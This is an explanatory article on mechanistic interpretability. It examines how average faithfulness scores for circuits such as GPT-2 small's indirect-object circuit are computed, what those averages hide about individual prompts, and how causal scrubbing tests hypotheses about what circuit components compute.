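# Average Faithfulness Scores for Neural Network Circuits and What They Hide About Individual Inputs

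## Circuits, ablation and two kinds of explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers looked for circuits first in networks that recognise images and later in language models, which predict the next piece of a text. To test a circuit, they disable the rest of the network, run the circuit on many prompts, and measure how closely its behaviour matches that of the whole network. They call this measure the circuit's faithfulness and usually report it as an average over the prompts.

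Someone who learns that a circuit recovers most of a behaviour on average may take this to explain how the model produces the behaviour in general, or why it gave one particular answer. A high average is better evidence for the general explanation than for the particular one. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the parts of the network and how the tests work.

### Components, nodes and edges

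Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The network's layers then update these vectors in sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing itself, but all communication between layers goes through it.

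Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks do this reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, reads from their streams in proportion to those weights, and writes the result into the current token's stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. In each layer, an MLP block follows the heads and transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each,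 for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate contributions, one from the original vector and one from each earlier component. It is therefore natural to draw the network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when it is drawn this way. A circuit is a subgraph, which researchers specify by listing either its nodes or its edges. A list of edges is more specific because it can include a head's effect on one later head and leave out its effect on another. Some circuits are more specific still and include a head only at certain token positions.

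### Indirect object identification

Researchers have most closely examined the circuit for a small grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". John is the subject of the main clause and Mary is its indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in their paper *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with common places and objects and with names from a list of 100 English first names. Every filler is one token long, so prompts from the same template line up token by token.

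Researchers label the prompts by the order of the names, using A for the indirect object and B for the subject. The last letter is the answer the model should supply.

| Format | Prompt | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for | Mary |
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for | Mary |
| ABC | When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for | none |

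The ABC prompts have the same grammar but three different names. No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one person as the recipient. Researchers use these prompts to get activations that lack the clue to the answer.

One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose does this with 26 attention heads. In the John-and-Mary prompt, some heads at the second "John" attend back to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat, together with its position. Heads at the final word, "for", pick up that signal and pass it to the name mover heads, which as a result attend less to "John". They attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the circuit includes each of them only at particular positions, so it contains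 only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

The usual measure of success on the task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5. The logit difference is 3.5, and because softmax exponentiates logits, "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". A difference of zero means the two names are equally probable, and a negative one means "John" is more probable. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability was only 49%, however, because many other words can follow "for". The logit difference ignores those words, so a damaged network could keep its full logit difference while hardly ever producing either name.

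### Ablation in one pass

Ablation means replacing an internal activation, such as the output of a head, with a value that does not carry the current input's information. To test a circuit on the John-and-Mary prompt, a researcher might first run the network on some ABC prompts and store each component's output. The researcher then runs the network on the John-and-Mary prompt, replacing the output of each component outside the circuit with a stored value before later components use it. The components inside the circuit compute as usual, but their inputs now mix genuine and replaced contributions. Finally, the researcher measures the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". If the difference was 3.5 in the intact network, a result of 3.1 means the circuit has reproduced most of the behaviour on this prompt, while 0.2 means it has failed.

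In the notation of Miller and colleagues, with *M* for the full network, *C* for the circuit and *x* for the prompt, the ablated run is

*F*(*x*) = *M*(*x* | do(*a* = *ã*)), for every activation *a* outside *C*,

where *ã* is the replacement value and "do" marks an intervention: the researcher sets *a* to *ã* whatever the network would have computed there.

Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for an activation. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over a reference distribution, which is the set of prompts that supply the replacements. Resample ablation uses its value on a single other prompt from that distribution. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual output of an earlier one as a constant offset. When they tried zero ablation, the results were noisy. A mean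 over ABC prompts removes whatever varies among them, such as which name a head is passing on, and preserves whatever they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit can score quite differently under different ablations.

The researcher must also decide what to overwrite. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives. "Everything outside the circuit" may not include every type of component. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and let all the MLP blocks run, and GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all with every MLP block after the first layer knocked out. Their circuit therefore describes what the attention heads contribute when the MLP blocks still work. The ablated network's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's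 3.56.

### Explaining a tendency and explaining a single run

The question of why GPT-2 small tends to favour the indirect object across prompts like these is about a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard account, in which a disposition has stimulus conditions and a characteristic manifestation. Salt is soluble, for example, in that it dissolves when put in water. Dispositions concern possible as well as actual behaviour, so a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the model's tendency extends to sentences that nobody has typed, and the prompts in an experiment are only a sample of the sentences it covers. A language model's disposition is therefore how it tends to respond across a specified range of inputs and contrasts. Here, the inputs are two-name sentences and the contrast is between the two names.

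One can also ask why the model favoured "Mary" when it ran on this particular sentence. That question is about a processing episode, one run of the model on one input, and the answer has to describe what happened in that run. Philosophers similarly distinguish between general and singular causal claims. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of a general claim and "the drought caused the famine" as an example of a singular one.

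Wu and Barez draw much the same distinction for circuits. They call a circuit for a whole dataset a capability circuit and a circuit for one input a query circuit, and they argue that users often need query circuits. For example, a clinician who consults a medical AI wants to know why it recommended surgery for a particular patient. With a budget of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a standard search method found a capability circuit that recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on an IOI dataset. The circuits it found for single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute this gap to noise in the method's scores for individual edges, which averaging over a dataset reduces. They think small circuits for single prompts exist but the method misses them.

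A general causal truth does not establish what happened in an individual case. Glennan (2011) points out in *Singular and General Causal Relations* that smoking causes lung cancer, although not everyone who smokes gets it. Even when the usual effect occurs, the usual cause may have played no part in it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient with a terminal disease dies of an accidental morphine overdose before the disease would have killed her.

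GPT-2 small has a similar structure. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. A set of heads that can produce "Mary" when others are knocked out may therefore not have produced it in the intact run. This limits ablation tests even on a single prompt, before any averaging.

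An average faithfulness score bears directly on the disposition. The tendency is itself a pattern over many prompts, and an average over a sample of them estimates how much of the pattern's overall strength the circuit can reproduce. To reach the single episode, the argument has to run as follows:

1. Averaged over IOI prompts, the circuit reproduces most of the logit difference.
2. The network processes all IOI prompts alike.
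3. Therefore the circuit explains why the network favoured "Mary" on this prompt.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 2. "Alike" has to mean at least that the same components carry out the computation on every prompt and that the circuit captures about the same share of it each time. The average cannot test this premise, because the ablated network would have an average logit difference of 3.10 whether it scored 3.10 on every prompt or 5.00 on half of them and 1.20 on the rest.

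Premise 2 is plausible, since the prompts come from a few templates and one short procedure solves them all. But the network need not use a single procedure, and there is evidence that it does not. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. The circuits fell into clusters, which in GPT-2 depended heavily on the order of the names, and heads received systematically different signals from one cluster to the next. Their method selects components by their effect on where heads attend, not by faithfulness under ablation, so the result does not show that the published circuit fails on either name order. It is still a reason not to take premise 2 for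 granted, even for prompts as similar as the ABBA and BABA versions of one sentence.

It remains open what a high average guarantees about the individual inputs behind it, and which disposition the average measures. Like "fragile", "the ability to do IOI" leaves the stimulus conditions and the manifestation unstated. In a faithfulness test, the researcher specifies them by choosing the prompts, the wrong answer for comparison and the reference distribution. If the reference distribution consists of ABC prompts, the substituted activations still carry the information that a name comes next. The circuit then has to explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", while the rest of the network may still explain why it predicts a name rather than some other word.

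## How logit-difference recovery is calculated and averaged

Wang and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's 87% score by comparing two averages. Other researchers average in a different order or subtract a baseline first, which can give the same circuit a very different score.

### The test behind the 87%

Because the circuit includes each head only at particular positions, Wang and colleagues treat every pair of a head and a token position as a separate node. The test runs as follows:

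1. For each of the 15 sentence templates, run the network on ABC prompts made from that template, and average each node's output over them.
2. Run the intact network on an IOI prompt, then run it again with every node outside the circuit set to its average for that template, and record both logit differences.
3. Repeat step 2 on many prompts, and average the two sets of logit differences separately.

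The averages in step 1 are separate for each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Averaging across templates would blur this grammatical information, which the test is meant to preserve.

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute difference between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's. The full model averages 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, so they differ by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's average. The circuit therefore recovers the other 87%.

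An absolute difference is the same whether a circuit falls short of the model or overshoots it. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup name movers and the negative name movers (two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to). Its logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.1, which could mean a recovery of 97% or 103%. The simpler circuit is better on faithfulness alone, but Wang and colleagues prefer the larger one because of a further test, completeness. This test checks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same heads are knocked out of both.

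The 87% also depends on how many ABC prompts go into each average. Miller and colleagues estimate that the original calculation used about seven per template, and they found that the score rises steadily as more are added. In a post about their paper, they report that about four prompts are enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still reflects the particular names in them, which push the model toward particular wrong answers, and that this effect averages out in a larger sample. If so, the published figure somewhat understates what the circuit recovers.

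### Ratio of averages and average of ratios

Let *M* be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and *F* the circuit's. The percentage that Wang and colleagues report is a ratio of averages:

E[*F*] / E[*M*] × 100

One could instead calculate the percentage on each prompt and then average the percentages. This is an average of ratios:

E[*F* / *M*] × 100

When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit both ways, the average of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of averages. They add that a reviewer of the original paper had raised the issue. Wang and colleagues replied that the mean is linear, so the average difference in logits equals the difference in average logits. This is true, but the percentage is a ratio, and the average of ratios generally does not equal the ratio of averages.

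The two can differ a lot, for example when the model strongly favours the correct name on one prompt and barely favours it on another.

| | Model (*M*) | Circuit (*F*) | Recovery (*F* / *M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident prompt | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| Close prompt | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.25 | 593% |

The ratio of averages is 2.25 / 2.05, or about 110%, while the average of ratios is about 593%. The circuit's logit difference differed from the model's by 0.6 on the confident prompt and by 1.0 on the close one. These errors are similar in size, but on the close prompt the error is ten times the model's logit difference, which is the divisor in the ratio.

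The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the recoveries on single prompts. Write *r*ᵢ for the recovery on prompt *i*, so that *F*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ. Then

E[*F*] / E[*M*] = Σ *F*ᵢ / Σ *M*ᵢ = Σ (*M*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ) / Σ *M*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ / Σ *M*ⱼ.

Each prompt's weight is proportional to the model's own logit difference on that prompt, and the weights add up to 1. In the example, the confident prompt has a weight of 4.0 / 4.1, or 98%, and the close prompt has 2%. A circuit that does well on prompts where the model is confident can therefore get a good score even if it does badly on every close prompt.

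When the model prefers the wrong name on a prompt, *M*ᵢ is negative, and so is that prompt's weight. Suppose the model's logit differences are 4 on one prompt and −1 on another, and the circuit's are 3.4 and −1. The circuit reproduces the model's mistake exactly and scores 2.4 / 3, or 80%. If it instead gave 0.2 on the second prompt, correctly preferring the right name, it would score 3.6 / 3, or 120%. The score rises because the ratio of averages measures the circuit's total preference for correct answers relative to the model's, and failing to reproduce an error adds to the circuit's total. This hardly matters for IOI, where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only 0.7% of prompts, but it could matter a good deal on a task that the model often gets wrong.

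The gap between the two scores is also informative. From the definition of covariance,

E[*F*] / E[*M*] = E[*r*] + Cov(*r*, *M*) / E[*M*].

If the model's average logit difference is positive, the average of ratios is higher than the ratio of averages exactly when recovery and the model's logit difference are negatively correlated. Miller and colleagues' result therefore implies that the IOI circuit tends to recover a larger percentage on prompts where the model's logit difference is smaller. A circuit that gave a logit difference of 3.1 on every prompt, regardless of the model's logit difference, would produce this pattern.

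Miller and colleagues call the average of ratios the more natural measure. It gives each prompt equal weight, and a circuit that exactly reproduces a model's mistake scores 100% on that prompt. But the ratio can grow without bound as *M* approaches zero, and a few IOI prompts have recoveries above 10,000%, enough to dominate a mean over hundreds of prompts. A median of the ratios would avoid this. The ratio of averages is the better estimate of how much of the model's overall preference for the indirect object the circuit recovers, but it is a poor guide to how the circuit does on a typical prompt.

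### Subtracting a baseline

Neither formula allows for a preference that survives when nothing of the circuit is left. A network in which every component has been ablated may still favour one answer, because the average activations favour it, and a plain percentage would credit the circuit with that preference. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract it:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

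Here *m* is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, averaged over the dataset. *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, the model with everything ablated. Suppose the average logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 3.1 for the circuit and 1.5 for the empty circuit. The plain ratio of the circuit's average to the full model's is 89%. But the circuit is only 1.6 above the empty circuit, while the full model is 2.0 above it, so *f* is 0.80. If the empty circuit's average logit difference is zero, *f* equals the plain ratio.

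Marks and colleagues used the formula on circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The nodes of these circuits are features, which are directions in the model's activations found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The researchers left the early layers intact and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward. Early layers mostly respond to particular words, so a circuit found on one set of sentences may lack the features for words that occur only in another.

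The meaning of a given value of *f* depends on how the researcher empties the circuit. Marks and colleagues used averages over the dataset, so their baseline is a model that has information about the task but not about the particular sentence. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used activations from a counterfactual prompt, a similar prompt with a different correct answer. With every component replaced in this way, the model should prefer the counterfactual prompt's answer. If it prefers that answer as strongly as the intact model prefers the right one, then *m*(∅) = −*m*(*G*), and the formula becomes

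*f* = ½ × (1 + *m*(*C*) / *m*(*G*)).

On this scale, a circuit with no preference between the answers scores 0.5, and one with 87% of the model's logit difference scores 0.935. Circuits that score 0.9 in studies with different baselines may therefore be quite different.

### Scores below 0 and above 1

When the full model scores higher than the empty circuit, *f* is negative if the circuit favours the correct answer less than the empty circuit does. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on a task in which the model has to remember which object is in which box. Its *f* was −0.17, which means it favoured the counterfactual answer slightly more than their baseline did, a model whose activations all came from the counterfactual prompt.

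A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens when the ablated components, on balance, reduce the full model's preference for that answer. Negative name movers have this effect, so a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1. Such a score is as unfaithful as one equally far below 1, though it may look better.

Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which let any two heads in the circuit communicate even if the circuit had no edge between them. Miller and colleagues used a stricter test, ablating every edge outside the circuit, and found that average recovery was close to 150%. The median was also well over 100%, so the circuit as specified exaggerates the model's preference on most prompts, not just on a few extreme ones that inflate the average.

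Hanna and Mueller (2024) report a more extreme case in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied sentences that lead a reader toward one structure and may turn out to have another. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. They measured how strongly Pythia-70M favoured one continuation over the other. A circuit of 65 features for such sentences had a faithfulness of 3.48, and a circuit of 155 features for another type of sentence had 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably scored 3.48 because it lacks many of the features that promote the comma. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved toward 1 slowly and not always steadily. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds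 of features, too many to interpret by hand.

There is another possible explanation. Hanna and Mueller say that they follow Marks and colleagues, but the formula they print is an average of ratios:

E[(*m*(*C*, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*)) / (*m*(*G*, *x*) − *m*(∅, *x*))]

The dataset has only 24 sentences of each type. If 23 of them scored exactly 1 and the last scored 60.5, the average would be 3.48. A sentence would score 60.5 if the full model were 0.05 above the baseline and the circuit about 3 above it. The movement toward 1 does not rule this out, because every ratio must approach 1 as the circuit expands to include the full model. The median over the 24 sentences, or the ratio of averages, would help show whether the circuit overshoots generally or only on a few sentences.

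### Averaging over circuit sizes

A circuit's score also depends on its size, since adding components eventually brings *f* to 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore score methods for finding circuits, not single circuits. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and pairs every prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. The measure *m* is the logit difference between the answers to the two prompts, and components outside the circuit take their values from the counterfactual one. The benchmark uses the normalised formula and combines the results in two ways:

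- The integrated circuit performance ratio is CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*.
- The integrated circuit-model distance is CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*.

*C*ₖ is the circuit that the method finds when it may use at most a proportion *k* of the network's edges. To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of the neurons in a component, each outgoing edge counts as the fraction included:

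|*C*| = Σ |*N*ᵤ ∩ *N*꜀| / |*N*ᵤ|, summed over the edges (*u*, *v*) in *C*,

where *N*ᵤ is the set of neurons in component *u* and *N*꜀ the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of possible edges gives the proportion.

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. If a method's circuits scored 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, its CPR would be 1, the same as for circuits that matched the model at every size. Its CMD would be 0.5, because the absolute value keeps an overshoot at one size from canceling a shortfall at another.

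Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They estimate the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The larger sizes are much further apart, so they count for much more. The circuit with half the edges has a weight of 0.40, and the full model, where *f* is 1 by definition, has 0.25. All the circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of about 0.07. The limit of 1,000 edges that Wu and Barez set for GPT-2 small is 3% of that model's edges, so circuits small enough for a person to study hardly affect the total.

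With these weights, a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole network would have a CMD of 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25. Randomly chosen circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small also had a CMD of 0.75, while the best methods got 0.02 or 0.03. One method had a CMD of 0.84 for IOI in Llama-3.1 8B, which is possible only if *f* was below 0 or above 2 at some size.

Researchers disagree about whether overshooting should count against a method. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls CMD flawed because methods that correctly identify components with negative contributions get worse scores. A method that recognises the negative name movers and leaves them out will overshoot, which worsens its CMD. This criticism is fair if the aim is to find the components that help the model succeed, and CPR serves that aim. *Findings of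 the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition between circuit-finding methods, suggests CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. For that purpose, a circuit without the negative name movers is incomplete because they are part of the algorithm.

Neither score has known limits on a real network, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and checked how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the rest. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of ablating each edge separately, had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small. On the trained model it scored 0.28 out of a perfect 1, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and they ran this slow method on fewer examples. Still, it suggests that a method's success at reproducing behaviour in one network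 is weak evidence that it will find the right edges in another.

Mueller and colleagues take their formula from Marks and colleagues, who define *m*(*C*) as an average over the dataset. If Mueller and colleagues use the same definition, *f* is again a ratio of averages, and the absolute value in CMD is taken only after averaging over prompts. Errors on different prompts can then offset each other, although errors at different circuit sizes cannot. Suppose the model has the same logit difference on every prompt, the empty circuit has a logit difference of zero, and another circuit doubles the model's logit difference on half the prompts and reduces it to zero on the rest. That circuit's *f* would be exactly 1, so it would add nothing to the method's CMD.

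## How causal scrubbing scores a hypothesis

Logit-difference recovery measures how much of a behaviour a set of components can reproduce, but it does not test what those components compute. The IOI circuit would still score 87% if Wang and colleagues were wrong about which heads detect the repeated name and which copy the answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test claims about both which components produce a behaviour and what they compute. The researcher replaces activations with their values on other inputs, using only replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and then checks whether the network's loss, a measure of how bad its answers are, has risen.

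### Stating a hypothesis

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, define a hypothesis as three things:

- *G* is a graph of the network's computation, usually ending with the loss. Researchers may group or split components as they like, provided the graph gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset.
- *I* is an interpretation graph. Its nodes are features that a person can understand, such as whether a number exceeds 3.
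- *c* is a map that pairs each node of *I* with a different node of *G*. Wherever *I* has an edge, *G* must have one between the corresponding nodes.

The map specifies which activation carries a feature, but not how the activation encodes it. Under the hypothesis, any part of *G* that the map leaves out is unimportant. A hypothesis can also specify the important paths without specifying any features, much as a circuit does.

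A small network, adapted from an example by Chan and colleagues, receives three digits and should answer True if the first or the second exceeds 3. Nodes A, B and C each read all three digits, and node D combines their outputs into an answer. According to the hypothesis, A computes whether the first digit exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, and D computes whether either does. C and the third digit are unimportant under this hypothesis.

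### The algorithm

The first step is to expand *G* into a tree, so that every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. A component that feeds two later components appears twice. The researcher can then supply different inputs to different paths. The algorithm chooses those inputs by working backward from the output:

1. Draw an original input at random from the dataset and keep its label.
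2. For each important node that feeds the current one, draw a replacement at random from the inputs that give the node's feature the same value as the current input does.
3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, draw a single input from the whole dataset and use their activations on it.
4. Move to each important node in turn, treat its replacement as the current input, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every path reaches the network's inputs.
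5. Run the tree and compute the loss against the original label.

Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), whose label is True. The draws might go as follows:

| Node | Requirement | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | First or second digit exceeds 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (1, 8, 4) |
| A | First digit is at most 3, as in (1, 8, 4) | (2, 9, 0) |
| B | Second digit exceeds 3, as in (1, 8, 4) | (7, 5, 1) |
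| C | None | (0, 3, 9) |

A takes only its first digit, 2, from the input in the table. Its other two digits are unimportant under the hypothesis, so they come from another random input. If that input is (6, 1, 8), A runs on (2, 1, 8). B keeps only the 5 and might run on (3, 5, 2). If the hypothesis is true, A's output means "no", B's means "yes", and D outputs True, which matches the label. The network never receives (5, 6, 7). A's first digit can change from 5 to 2, which is on the other side of 3, because the hypothesis implies that nothing after D depends on which of the two digits was large.

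Now suppose the network works as described, but a researcher claims that B alone determines the answer. The input (8, 0, 4) is labeled True only because of its first digit. The hypothesis treats A as unimportant, so the algorithm may run A on an input that begins with 1, while B still receives a second digit of 3 or less. The network then wrongly answers False. If the digits are uniformly random, such swaps make it wrong on about 19% of runs.

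Step 3 uses one input for all the unimportant nodes that feed the same important node, and separate inputs for those that feed different important nodes. If each unimportant node had its own input, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn an attention layer as one node or as several heads.

Each replacement, taken alone, has the same distribution as an ordinary input. This is because the original input falls into each group of equivalent inputs with probability proportional to the group's size, and the replacement is then drawn uniformly from that group. But the paths no longer share one input, so the network may combine activations that never occur together in a normal run. Chan and colleagues prove that the replacements are as random as possible (they have maximum entropy) given the relationships between features that the hypothesis requires them to preserve.

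### Loss recovered

The average loss over many such runs is the scrubbed loss. To put it on a scale, Chan and colleagues compare it with the model's ordinary loss and a random baseline:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − model loss)

This has the same form as the normalised faithfulness of Marks and colleagues, with a different baseline. To get the random loss, Chan and colleagues keep the model's outputs and shuffle the labels. They want to explain why the model makes its guesses, and someone with no explanation could only propose that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs. Shuffling the labels gives the loss expected if that were true.

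The baseline is worse than an uninformed guess. In the three-digit example, 84% of the labels are True, so always answering True gives an error rate of 16%. Shuffling the labels of a perfect model gives 27%, because the model still answers False on 16% of inputs, and most of those inputs now have the label True. With error rate as the loss, the false hypothesis about B recovers 29%, while always answering True would recover 40% without using the input.

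Chan and colleagues treat the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and call it "not very meaningful as a fraction". It can be negative or exceed 100%, and recovering 72% does not mean that a hypothesis explains 72% of the computation.

### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each, and it correctly classifies 99.99% of the random strings they used. Based on earlier work, they believed the model runs two tests. The count test checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test checks that, reading from right to left, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones.

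In the simplest hypothesis, two heads carry the result of the count test and a third carries the result of the horizon test. Later versions refine it and add detail about how the heads get these results. The table also includes a constant guess, which gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced because 26% of them are.

| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
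| Three heads, with the count test also requiring an opening parenthesis first | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Three heads, with the plain count test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Refined hypothesis plus detail on the horizon test | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Refined hypothesis plus detail on both tests | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, but its loss of 1.22 is about twice that of the constant guess. The Redwood researchers acknowledged this after publication and said they should have included the comparison. On this task, any hypothesis that recovers less than about 87% does worse than the constant guess.

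The scale is so generous because the model is extremely confident. Its loss on a string is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. After shuffling, about 39% of its answers disagree with their labels, so an average loss of 4.30 means a loss of about 11 per disagreement, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

The researchers maintain that the 72% hypothesis is still informative. Scrubbing swaps in real activations, so the network still assigns high probability to its answers even when the swaps make them wrong. The researchers expect that rescaling and shifting its outputs to match its accuracy after scrubbing would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. This is only a prediction, but the accuracy figures support it. The scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering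 "unbalanced". Keeping its answers but giving each a probability of 82% would lower the loss to about 0.47.

Differences between percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves. One hypothesis, which added that two of the heads rely on a particular first-layer head for the count test, recovered 88%. When Chan and colleagues replaced that head's output with its value on a random input, the network still recovered 84%, so the evidence that the head matters on these paths is the four-point difference. A high percentage also doesn't show that a feature is the right one. The plain count test recovered 88% even though it omits the heads' check of the first parenthesis. The test gives the same result with or without that check on most strings, so most swaps that one version permits are harmless under the other.

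A more detailed hypothesis can score a lower percentage without being worse, because it usually permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail. The separate accounts of the two tests have losses of 0.53 and 0.68, which add up to almost exactly the loss of 1.22 for both together.

### Twenty-four ways to add four digits

Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained network for certain, so it is hard to tell whether scrubbed loss reflects how accurate a hypothesis is. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests this on a hand-built graph that adds four digits in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of addition, and scored each with 10,000 resamples, using the squared error of the sum as the loss.

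The true hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0, and shuffled labels gave 68.2. Exchanging the two digits that the graph adds first did not change the loss, because their sum is the same either way. Other changes raised the loss, and hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses. This is good evidence that the method can rank hypotheses when the network makes no errors. The same post gives two counterexamples in which the network does make errors, and a false hypothesis recovers the full loss because errors on different inputs cancel.

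All 24 hypotheses predict the same final answer, but causal scrubbing can distinguish them because each one assigns the intermediate sums to separate nodes. A hypothesis with a single node, "this graph computes the sum", would also have a scrubbed loss of 0, but it wouldn't specify the order of addition.

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. QuickSort and MergeSort, for example, sort a list in different ways but return the same result. If a researcher matches a whole sorting procedure to one node, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between the two. It uses a node's feature only to group equivalent inputs, and both procedures produce the same groups, so they permit the same swaps and get the same scrubbed loss. In the three-digit example, A might subtract 3 and check the sign, or look the digit up in a list from 4 to 9. To tell these apart,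 the researcher would have to divide A into smaller nodes and make a claim about each.

Extensional equivalence also lets researchers write hypotheses that pass the test but explain nothing. They may replace *G* with any graph that has the same outputs on the dataset, and an appendix to *Causal scrubbing* points out that this includes a lookup table. If the model performs perfectly, they can replace its loss with a function that always returns zero. Two procedures that agree on every input in the dataset may also differ on new ones.

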